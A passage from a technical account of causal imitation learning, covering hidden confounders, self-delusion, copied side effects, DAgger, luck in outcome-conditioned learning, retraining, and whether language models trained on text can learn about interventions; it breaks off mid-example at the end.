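The imitator should then choose each action as often as the demonstrator did at the same values of those variables. Once the variables block the back-door paths, the demonstrator's choice carries no information about anything else that affects the outcome, so choosing at random with the same frequencies gives the same results. In the motorway model, the path X ← L → Y stays open, and imitation fails. If the tail light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, there would be no arrow from L to Y, and Z alone would pass the test.

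Using more recorded variables can make imitation worse. In a simulation based on motorway recordings, the data also included the braking of a car in the left-hand lane. Its driver saw the same tail light, and the weather affected both that driver's braking and the outcome. The neighbour's braking was therefore a collider, like the check-up in the supplement example. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the imitator's distribution of outcomes and the drivers', where zero is a perfect match. The distance was 0.002 for an imitator that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.29 for one that also used the neighbour's braking.

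An investigator can sometimes calculate the effect of an action even when an imitator cannot match the demonstrator's results, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a demonstrator's action copies a hidden coin, a recorded variable W copies the action, and the outcome is good when W matches the coin. This model has the front-door graph, so an investigator who records the outcome can in general calculate the effect of the action. The demonstrator always succeeds, but an imitator that cannot see the coin succeeds half the time whatever it does. In a chain X → W → Y with Y unrecorded, by contrast, nobody can calculate the effect of X on Y from the records, but an imitator that chooses each value of X as often as the demonstrator did will get the demonstrator's results.

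The test uses only the graph. Using the frequencies in the records as well sometimes makes it possible to match the demonstrator when the graph alone is not enough. In another example with the front-door graph, the demonstrator chooses action 1 in 18 percent of cases and succeeds in 82 percent. The front-door formula gives a success rate of 18 percent for always choosing action 1 and 82 percent for always choosing action 0. Always choosing action 0 therefore matches the demonstrator's success rate, while copying the demonstrator's action frequencies would succeed in only 0.18 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.82 = 70 percent of cases. This approach requires a record of success, or of some variable that carries the action's whole effect on success.

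*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the graphical test to tasks with several decisions in a row, again with a necessary and sufficient condition. Both tests depend on a correctly drawn graph that includes the variables missing from the recordings.

### How hidden information relates to self-delusion

Researchers disagree about whether this is the same problem as self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues state in a footnote that self-delusion is "unrelated to the problem arising from observational confounding". In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) write that Zhang and colleagues had already described the same problem.

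The two-box problem contains both errors. An imitator that does not know where the prize is will open the wrong box half the time, the kind of loss that Zhang and colleagues study. If the imitator also becomes certain that a box holds the prize because it chose to open that box, it has made the error called self-delusion. Treating the choice as an intervention removes this false certainty but does not help the imitator find the prize.

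Either error can occur without the other. An imitator with no memory of its own actions cannot delude itself, but it may still lack the demonstrator's information. The opposite case could arise in the motorway simulation where the imitator matched the drivers' results. Suppose the imitator slows down and then has to predict whether the neighbouring car will brake. In the recordings, a driver who slowed down had often seen a tail light that the neighbour saw too. If the imitator treats its own slowing down as evidence of such a light, it will expect the neighbour to brake when the neighbour has no reason to, even though it drives as well as the demonstrators.

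Both errors begin with a hidden variable that influenced the demonstrator, but they need different remedies. If a system lacks information, its engineer needs to add a sensor or find a set of variables that passes the graphical test. If the problem is self-delusion, the engineer needs to make the system treat its own actions as interventions when it learns from them. In a long task with informative feedback, this second change can also make up for the missing information. For example, the learner that treated its pulls of the five-armed machine as interventions eventually worked out which arm was best without being told.

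### Copying a side effect

An imitator can go wrong even when its inputs contain everything the demonstrator used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered drives well, because it has to use the view of the road.

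Testing on recordings does not reveal this. Suppose a driver brakes five times in 1,000 seconds, for 20 seconds each time. The rule "brake if the light was on a second ago" is wrong only when braking starts or stops, ten times in all, so it predicts the driver correctly 99 percent of the time. But a car that follows the rule and sets off with its brakes released will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the error in five simulated control tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's inputs. In the video game Pong, for example, they printed the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. Networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better than the others but scored lower when they played.

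The team found the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Dequan Wang and others, which used a realistic video game. Networks that received the car's recent path as well as the current view predicted held-out driving better, but when they drove the car, they covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The number of collisions varied widely between runs.

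A car that repeats what it has just done resembles a deluded learner that keeps pulling the same arm, and a longer history can make both errors worse. One way to distinguish them is to give the system the hidden variable, which removes self-delusion but would not stop a network from copying the brake light. In the control tasks of Vuorio and colleagues, networks of the same design performed well when given the hidden variable, which suggests that the others performed worse because of self-delusion rather than a habit of copying past actions.

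De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could imitate the demonstrator using any subset of its inputs. To find out which inputs matter, they let the network act with different subsets and favoured those that earned high rewards. In two of the tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. They also tried asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions, which worked with few questions in the same two tasks but not in the video games. Both methods need inputs that represent causes and side effects separately. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one task so that every number mixed the two, performance fell.

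Learning from people's preferences can produce the same error as imitation. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes work by Tien and others on systems that learn what people want from their choices between two recorded behaviours. In three robot tasks, the systems treated features that merely accompanied good behaviour as what people valued, even after large numbers of comparisons.

### Drift into unfamiliar situations

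A small error can also lead an imitator into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it has no recordings to guide it and further errors are likely. For example, suppose a learner must set a row of 100 lamps to alternate between on and off. It sets each lamp by looking at the one before, and makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. If somebody corrected every lamp before the learner set the next, the learner would get about one wrong. Without corrections, after one mistake every later lamp is wrong until a second mistake restores the pattern, and the expected number of wrong lamps is about 29.

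The figure comes from a formula that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quote in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. More generally, an imitator that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make up to T²ε errors over T steps. The probability that it makes a mistake within those steps is at most Tε, and its first mistake can lead to errors at every later step.

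Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gathers training data from the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) phrases step 3 as a question to the demonstrator: "Do I agree with the learner's action?"

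After enough rounds, the imitator's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations collected, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If mistakes are irreversible, however, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows in proportion to T² again.

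Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. With ordinary imitation, training on more of the human demonstrator's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator always jumped well in advance, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. An imitator trained with DAgger learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units of a stage roughly 4,250 long. The demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so some of the remaining gap may be due to information the imitator lacked.

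Drift can occur without a hidden variable and, unlike self-delusion, shrinks as the learner's predictions improve. DAgger helps with both because its training data include the learner's own actions and the actions the demonstrator would have chosen. It cannot help the motorway imitator, who still cannot see the tail lights when advised by a driver who can.

### Taking luck for skill

Some systems learn from good and bad attempts, each recorded with its outcome. A model can learn to predict the action from the situation and the final result. To use it, one specifies a good result, and the model predicts which action people took when they got that result. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021, works this way.

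Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that the method fails when chance affects the result. In their example the records contain three options equally often. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses 6, for an average of −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble, and never pays exactly 1. Of the attempts that earned 1, two thirds took the safe option and one third gambled. A model that asks for a result of 1 will copy those proportions and earn

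2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, when it could have had 1 for certain. More records would not help, because the proportions are already correct.

The result is a collider here because both the action and the draw influence it. Every gamble among the attempts that earned 1 was a win. The people in the records had no information that the model lacks, and the model makes only one choice, so it has no earlier action of its own to mistake for evidence. Ortega and colleagues nevertheless connect this error to self-delusion in cases where a hidden variable affects the result. The learner chooses which result to request, so the request is an action, but the model treats it as evidence that circumstances are favourable.

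Paster and colleagues proved that a learner can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an attempt reached the target would not help predict how the environment responded during the attempt. A score that partly reflects luck fails this condition. Their method, ESPER, replaces the score. It sorts attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group does not help predict how chance events turned out. It then gives each attempt its group's average score and trains a model to predict actions from the situation and that average. In the gambling example, each group could contain the attempts that chose the same option, and a learner given a target average of 1 will then always take the safe option.

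They compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, which estimates how much each action is worth. The highest possible average score in each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are each method's best scores, averaged over only three training runs. The researchers also designed the tasks to involve chance, because most standard tests of such methods involve little or none and so had hidden the problem.

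### Expecting to play badly later

A learner can also be too pessimistic about a plan because the players in its records seldom finished it properly. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later cards, and any other sequence loses.

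Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. One player in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half of all players open with a heart and half of those win, which is one player in four. Of the winners, then,

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

opened with a diamond. A model that imitates winners will open with a diamond only a third of the time, although that is the best opening. Having done so, it will play the other two diamonds without fail, since every winner who opened with a diamond did. The low figure reflects the random players' later mistakes, which the model would not repeat.

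The remedy is to let the model play, and to train it again on its own successes. In the second round, a model that opens with a diamond always wins, and one that opens with a heart still wins half the time. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues give the figure of 1/3, and the others follow from their procedure:

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
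|---|---|---|
| Random player | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Imitator of winners | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

In general, each round multiplies the probability of an action by the chance of success that follows it under the current policy:

new P(a | s) ∝ old P(a | s) × P(success | s, a),

where s is the current state of the game. Retraining on fresh attempts also helps with luck. In the gambling example, if success means earning exactly 1, the odds of the safe option against the gamble go from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, then 8 to 1.

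Douglas and colleagues proved that such retraining converges on an optimal policy. The proof assumes a game with finitely many states, actions and moves, in which each attempt ends in success or failure depending only on the final state and action. It also assumes that the player sees the whole current state, that the original players try every action in every state with positive probability, and that each model learns the successful attempts exactly.

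Convergence can be slow. If the card game had 20 rounds instead of 3, only about one random player in a million would play all diamonds. The imitator's odds of opening with a diamond would start at 1 to 262,144 and would have to double 18 times to become even. A training set of a few thousand games would probably not include the winning sequence.

The researchers used tic-tac-toe to test retraining. They first trained a small sequence model on all 255,168 possible games, then asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. They recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it on those and repeated the process. A win scored 1 and a draw ½. They measured incoherence as the relative entropy between the model's moves when asked to win and its moves when given no goal. Incoherence is zero if asking for a win doesn't change the model's moves.

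| | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round, but incoherence fell and then rose again, ending above its starting value for games where the model moved first. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. But the experiment does not show that lower incoherence caused the better scores. The model may have learned more about beating a random opponent by training on games against one.

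### Retraining against self-delusion

Douglas and colleagues showed with a simulated padlock that retraining on outcomes also corrects self-delusion. The padlock has 15 switches, each up or down, and opens when they match a secret code. A player flips one switch per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The demonstrators know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips.

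A model trained on the demonstrators' games can learn the first ten digits but not the last five. It also learns that the lock opens when a demonstrator stops flipping switches. When the model sets the last five switches itself, it treats its flips as if they were made by someone who knew the code, and so predicts that the lock will open.

The researchers let the model play, marked each game as a success or a failure, and trained it on the results. They measured delusion as the relative entropy between the model's predicted probability that the lock would open and the correct probability. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386.

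| Model | Delusion | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

In this experiment, delusion fell by almost seven eighths, but the success rate rose by less than one percentage point. Training on its own games taught the model that it might be wrong about the last five digits, but could not teach it what they were, because they changed every time. Knowing that it might be wrong should still help a player to keep trying new combinations, and Douglas and colleagues report that the retrained model is generally more likely to open the lock. The last row suggests that demonstrations are still worth having, because the model learned the ten fixed digits from them and random play hardly ever opened the lock.

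Like counterfactual teaching, retraining corrects the error because the model's own actions do not depend on the hidden digits. But retraining needs no demonstrator, and the model does not have to be told the hidden value. It needs only an environment that responds accurately and draws a new hidden value independently of what the model does. However, the model must act on its delusions to collect the data, which is harmless with a simulated padlock but may be dangerous on a motorway.

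### Inferring the hidden variable and using instruments

Another approach is to estimate the hidden variable, as Vuorio and colleagues did with a learner that first explored by itself. They compared their method with DAgger and with GAIL, which rewards a learner for behaving in ways that a second network cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. Such methods can in theory cope with hidden variables, but GAIL did worse than ordinary imitation in the two simulated walking tasks. In the lunar lander, it beat ordinary imitation but did not match their method.

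GAIL also failed on the five-armed machine, where the demonstrator pulls the best arm only 60 percent of the time. Vuorio and colleagues explain that a learner can always earn GAIL's highest reward with a policy that never varies, so the reward gives it no incentive to copy the demonstrator's randomness.

Their method assumes that the hidden variable stays the same throughout each attempt. Ice may cover one stretch of a road and not the next, so a driving system would need a more flexible method. The method also does not address drift. Even with a perfect estimate of the hidden variable, the learner may not know what to do in important situations that the demonstrations leave out.

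*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives a framework that covers hidden variables that the demonstrator can see, like the tail light, and ones that the demonstrator cannot. It treats self-delusion and the copied brake light as special cases. In the brake light case, the hazard on the road is the hidden common cause of the driver's braking and the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) classifies both cases the same way. This description of the brake light case fits a camera that misses the hazard. When the camera shows the hazard, as in the original example, nothing relevant is hidden, and covering the dashboard is enough.

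Disturbances that the demonstrator cannot see are a problem if they last. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, a 2023 paper, lists such "temporally correlated noise" among the recognised causes of failed imitation. Suppose a helmsman tries to correct half of a boat's distance from its course every second, and random gusts add to each movement. Each gust pushes equally hard for two seconds. If sₜ is the distance from the course and aₜ the boat's sideways movement in the next second, then

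aₜ = −0.5 sₜ + uₜ and sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ,

where uₜ is the combined push of the gusts. A gust that blew the boat to the right a second ago is still pushing it right, so the boat returns to its course more slowly than the helmsman intends. In the records, the slope of a on s is −0.25. An imitator that learns this slope will steer half as firmly as the helmsman.

The boat's position one second earlier can serve as an instrumental variable, because none of the gusts blowing now had begun to move the boat by then. If the gusts have a variance of 1, the earlier position has a covariance of −1.5 with the current movement and 3 with the current position. Dividing gives −1.5/3 = −0.5, which is the helmsman's true rule.

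This calculation assumes that the helmsman's rule is linear, that he reacts only to the current position, and that no gust lasts longer than two seconds. If gusts lasted three seconds, the position one second earlier would not be a valid instrument, but the position two seconds earlier would be. The records include position and movement but not gusts, so the investigator needs some other reason to believe that gusts die down within two seconds.

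## What training on text can teach about interventions

The imitators described so far learned from recordings of traffic, games and slot machines, but a language model learns from text, much of which is about causes. Pearl at first argued that no system that only fits data could learn about interventions, but he changed part of his view after trying ChatGPT.

### Pearl's argument about machine learning

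In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) placed nearly all machine learning of the time in the observational layer of his hierarchy. Answering a question in one layer requires information from that layer or a higher one. For example, a shop's sales records alone do not show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices.

Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve fitting, because it tries to avoid fitting the data too closely. Pearl replied that the objective makes no difference, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside the data stays in the observational layer.

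Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training a system to predict text teaches it, at best, the distribution of text.
2. By the causal hierarchy theorem, an observed distribution does not in general determine the effects of interventions.
3. So this training cannot teach a system the effects of interventions.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises concern different variables. The theorem is about interventions on the observed variables, which here are sentences. A distribution over sentences does not determine what would happen if somebody changed one of them. But the sentences may include "smoking causes lung cancer", which is about the effect of changing whether people smoke.

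### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a loophole in the theorem and defines it formally. One structural causal model is "meta" to another if we can use the first model's observational distribution to answer questions about interventions in the second.

Across countries, chocolate consumption and the number of Nobel laureates per head have a correlation of 0.79, and national wealth is a plausible common cause. A simplified version uses three fair coins for each country. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth coin and a second coin both land heads, and it has many laureates if the wealth coin and a third coin both do. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat more chocolate would leave the share of countries with many laureates at a quarter.

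The figures for chocolate and laureates cannot by themselves establish whether chocolate affects laureates. But suppose an encyclopedia contains the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates. A reader can learn from the graph that chocolate has no effect on laureates, even though reading it is only observation. The share under an intervention on chocolate would then be the same as the overall share, a quarter.

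Text can also contain false causal claims. A system trained on the medical literature of the 1990s, for instance, would have learned that hormone therapy protects the heart.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimises its training error. The model would then be repeating causal knowledge like a parrot. They do not claim to have proved this, and they consider a proof close to infeasible because it would have to identify the causal facts in the training data and show that they were the best answers by the training objective. Their experiments test only whether models give correct answers.

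One set of 20 questions asked about chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Another used made-up words ("Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg") in place of letters. The models date from 2020 to 2023:

| Model | Chains of letters | Chains of made-up words |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4 of 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Luminous | 10 of 20 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-3 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-4 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 6 |

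GPT-3 also answered all 20 letter questions correctly when the prompt included a few worked examples. Examples raised the scores of Luminous and OPT too, but partly because these models began to answer "yes" to every question, which is correct for 75 percent of them.

GPT-4 may have seen the letter questions in training, because an earlier version of the paper was already public. Its answers to the questions with made-up words, such as "Quab", are harder to explain as recitation, since few texts can have discussed those terms. GPT-4 could instead have learned the pattern "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" and applied it to new words. If the conjecture allows for that, it rules out much less than the word "parrot" suggests. These questions test deduction from causal statements, and none of them requires distinguishing P(y | x) from P(y | do(x)).

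GPT-3's answers to a trick question better support the parrot view. Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, GPT-3 chose the metal. When the prompt was extended with a statement that most people give this answer, followed by "but in reality", GPT-3 answered that they weigh the same. The added words contain no information about weight, but they often introduce a correction to a common mistake.

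### Pearl's later remarks

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl about his first reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He had tried ChatGPT on a firing squad puzzle in which a captain signals, two soldiers shoot and the prisoner dies. The puzzle is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. After some evasive answers and several more prompts, ChatGPT answered correctly that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway.

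Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said that a question with the same structure about inoculations would need the same prompting again. This prediction is testable, but in the interview he supported it only with his impression of the system.

Pearl gave a higher rating to systems that learn by trial and error, placing them at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program that has played many games has learned which of the moves it has tried leads more often to checkmate. In his view, it would need a causal model to infer anything about a move it has never tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has tried only separately.

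Pearl told Mackenzie that the hierarchy's restrictions no longer hold when the data are text. In an interview for The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said that language models do not violate them. The two remarks differ mainly in wording. Under the hierarchy, answering questions about interventions requires information about interventions, and language models get that information from text whose authors had already interpreted the evidence. Pearl added that the models also pick up those authors' biases.

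### Reading about experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that critics of language models have confused passive learning with learning from observational data. A learner is passive if it has no influence on what happens, whereas data are observational if nobody set the variable of interest. The results of an experiment are therefore still experimental when someone else reads about them. Internet text contains many such results, both in scientific articles and in everyday accounts, such as a programmer's description of tracking down a bug.

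The reader does need to know which results came from an experiment. In the hidden-coin model, X has no effect on Y, although they agree in 90 percent of observed cases. If an experimenter sets X at random, they agree in 50 percent. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of record without labels gives 70 percent agreement. A model in which Y copies X with a 30 percent error rate would produce the same pooled data, yet in that model setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that Y = 1 by 40 points. Phrases such as "we randomly assigned" preserve the distinction, provided that the learner uses them.

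### Learning to experiment by imitation

A passive learner might also pick up a method for discovering causes that no text has described. Lampinen and colleagues first argue that this is possible in principle. In their example, a demonstrator faces a series of systems, each with a different causal graph. In each system, the demonstrator sets every variable in turn, notes what happens, and then uses the results to reach a goal.

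A learner can easily imitate the first stage, which is a fixed sequence of actions. After carrying out that sequence on a new system, it has the same information about the graph as the demonstrator would have had. To choose the best action, it must then respond correctly to results it can see, and in principle it can learn to do that from examples.

The demonstrator in this argument has no private knowledge of the graph. It runs the same sequence of experiments whatever the graph is, and bases its later choices only on recorded results. Self-delusion is therefore not a danger, because the learner's own actions cannot mislead it about what a demonstrator would have known.

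The main experiment tested whether a trained network would generalise in this way. It used five variables, A to E, with a new random graph in every episode. The learner had five steps to experiment, and in each it could set one variable to 4 or −4. It then had to make a named variable as large as possible. The researchers trained it only to imitate the demonstrator's actions.

The training data left out one kind of causal link. In the demonstrations, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the tests, E depended mainly on D. The network had a separate input and action for each variable, so it could not treat D and E like any other pair. It still earned close to the highest possible reward.

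Simpler rules can also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the learner's choices with four of them:

- repeat the experiment after which the goal variable was highest;
- repeat the experiment that changed the goal variable most, reversing its sign if the change was downwards;
- set the variable with the steepest regression slope for the goal, taking each variable separately;
- do the same with a single regression that controls for all the other variables.

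The last two rules use only correlations. The one that considers each variable separately doesn't remove confounding, and the one that controls for all the other variables fails in a chain D → C → E. With weights of 2 and 1.5, setting D to 4 brings E to about 12, while setting C to 4 brings it to only about 6. But a regression that controls for C gives D a slope of zero. The learner's choices matched the best action significantly more often than they matched any of the four rules.

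The learner also needed to intervene during the test. The researchers trained and tested one version that skipped the experiments and another that watched the variables change naturally. Both did much worse than the learner that intervened, though the version that watched did better than the one that skipped the experiments. So the demonstrations had taught the learner how to investigate a new graph, but it still had to run the experiments to learn what the graph was.

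The learner also generalised less well when the demonstrations covered 428 graph structures instead of the original 1,277, and it did poorly with 195. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, it learned to experiment only on those five, including in combinations that were absent from its training.

### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game with objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the player earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature. The player first gets a magic wand to alter objects and test its guesses. In the final round it has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

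Networks learned this game much better when they also had to predict explanations that came with the demonstrations, for example, that the hidden feature is shape and the chosen object is the only square one.

In a related experiment, explanations resolved an ambiguity in the rewards. During training, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so no amount of such data could show which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Like an arrow in a causal graph, the explanations supplied an assumption that the data lacked. But wrong explanations would have had the same effect, since the networks chose by whichever feature the explanations mentioned.

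The last experiment tested Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and no training beyond predicting text. Its prompt contained four complete games in which only two of the three features mattered. It then played a game in which the third feature mattered. Chinchilla could generalise to the new feature only if the example games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it did best when they included both.

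This was a small test, and for each condition the researchers sampled ten sets of example games and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features. Chinchilla did worse when the player in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, especially if texture was the new feature. The result shows that learning to predict text can be enough for a model to transfer an experimental method to some extent. It contradicts an early version of the parrots paper, which predicted no generalisation at all. Chinchilla dates from 2022 and is a poor guide to the abilities of later models, many of which were also trained on their own outputs.

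Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that it removes the problem of confounding. Their graphs were small and had no cycles, and the learner could choose from only a few possible experiments.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough range of interventions.

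The two coin models show how the proof works. An agent bets on whether Y will be 1 or 0, without seeing either variable. It knows that somebody will set X to 1 with probability p and will otherwise set Y to 0. Write q for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Then Y will be 1 with probability pq, and the best bet changes from 0 to 1 when pq passes 1/2, that is, at

p = 1/(2q).

If the agent changes its bet at p = 0.556, then q must be 0.9, as in the copying model. In the hidden-coin model q is 0.5, and the agent would have no reason to bet on 1 at any p below 1. Someone who sees only the bets can therefore calculate the effect of X on Y. Richens and Everitt's general proof uses many such mixtures of interventions to recover the whole graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's reward.

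The agent need not be perfect. Its regret is the expected reward it gives up by not making the best decision. If regret never exceeds δ, the agent in the betting example may change its bet slightly too early or too late, so q lies between (1 − δ)/(2p) and (1 + δ)/(2p). With δ = 0.02 and a change at p = 0.556, q is between 0.88 and 0.92. Richens and Everitt prove that the error also grows in proportion to regret in general when regret is small, although weak causal links may then go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

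The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which change a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it or shifting it by a constant. This includes interventions on variables that the agent cannot see.
- The agent's policy can differ for each intervention, as if it knew which one had occurred.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. This covers prediction and diagnosis but excludes driving and most games.
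- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and the reward function is known.

Even then there are rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects the spread of an outcome but not its average. An agent that cares about the average has no reason to respond to such a variable. Work cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

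"Learned a causal model" here means that somebody could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not contain anything that resembles a graph. The theorem also does not explain how an agent could become so robust. Training on one observed distribution would not generally be enough, because the records of the coin models do not determine when an agent should change its bet. The first condition covers every mixture of interventions, so high scores on a finite set of tests do not show that a language model meets it.

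### Recall and inference

Some tests of causal reasoning mainly measure a model's recall of what people have written. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, by Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, found that language models produced correct causal arguments with high probability on a wide range of tasks. The models used descriptions of the variables, not the data. For example, a model can output the claim that altitude affects temperature without using any measurements.

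Such recall is useful, because investigators also use what they already know to draw the arrows of a causal graph. But it does not show that a model can work out the effect of an intervention it has never read about.

The ice cream table from the beginning of this account shows how a test could separate the two. Suppose a model receives the counts for the 1,000 days and has to give the probability of high crime if somebody sets ice cream sales low. The correct answer depends on what else the question contains:

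| Names of the variables | Causal graph in the question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, sales, crime | None | 0.40 |
| Made-up words | The word for weather influences the other two | 0.40 |
| Made-up words | The word for sales influences the word for weather, which influences the word for crime | 0.28 |
| Made-up words | None | The counts do not determine it |

Recall can help only with the first row, where a model can fill in the missing graph from general knowledge. The middle rows have identical counts but different answers, so a model has to use the graph it was given. In the last row a model should decline to give a number, and one that answers 0.28 has confused observing with intervening.

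Emadi (2026) describes language models' results on recent causal reasoning benchmarks as uneven, and suggests that one reason may be the amount of interventional information missing from observations. That explanation fits a model that has to work from raw records, but it applies less well to questions that people have already answered in print, because the missing information is then in the training text.

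In The Peterman Post interview, Pearl proposed a more demanding test, which would give a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, along with some experiments to run, and see whether it can do a scientist's work. He believes that language models would fail without access to articles from the internet. The networks in the five-variable task passed a small version of this test, but only after seeing demonstrations of that kind of work. Removing all articles would also remove whatever a language model had learned from them about how to experiment. A fairer test would keep the model's training unchanged and ask about variables that no article has described.

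## When a language model reads its own output as evidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the text so far. That text includes the model's own words in the same form as the user's. In the five-armed problem, a learner that treated its own pulls as evidence could become certain of the wrong arm. Whether the same error occurs in text depends on what human writers knew but left out of the training text, and on any training the model received after learning to predict that text.

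### The equations for text

Ortega and colleagues work through a sequence of four words. A person types x₁, the model generates x₂, the person types x₃, and the model must predict x₄. Let θ stand for whatever the writers of the training text knew that the model does not, such as their intentions or the facts in front of them. If people had written all three words, the model should infer θ from all three:

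P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₂ | θ, x₁) P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

But the model generated x₂ without knowing θ. The correct belief is therefore

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

The factor for x₂ has gone, but x₂ still appears in the factor for x₃, because a person's reply makes sense only in the light of what it answers. To predict the fourth word, the model averages over its beliefs about θ:

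P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) = Σ_θ P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃).

A model trained only to predict human text has learned P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃), which in general is a different distribution.

### A guessed author

Douglas and colleagues describe a model answering a question about a research paper whose author it can't identify. It guesses "Maxwell", reads its guess back, and continues as though Maxwell were the author.

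Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.3 that Maxwell wrote the paper. Human writers who discuss such a paper name Maxwell 95 percent of the time when he is the author and 2 percent of the time when he is not. (All these numbers are invented.) The model will then write his name with probability

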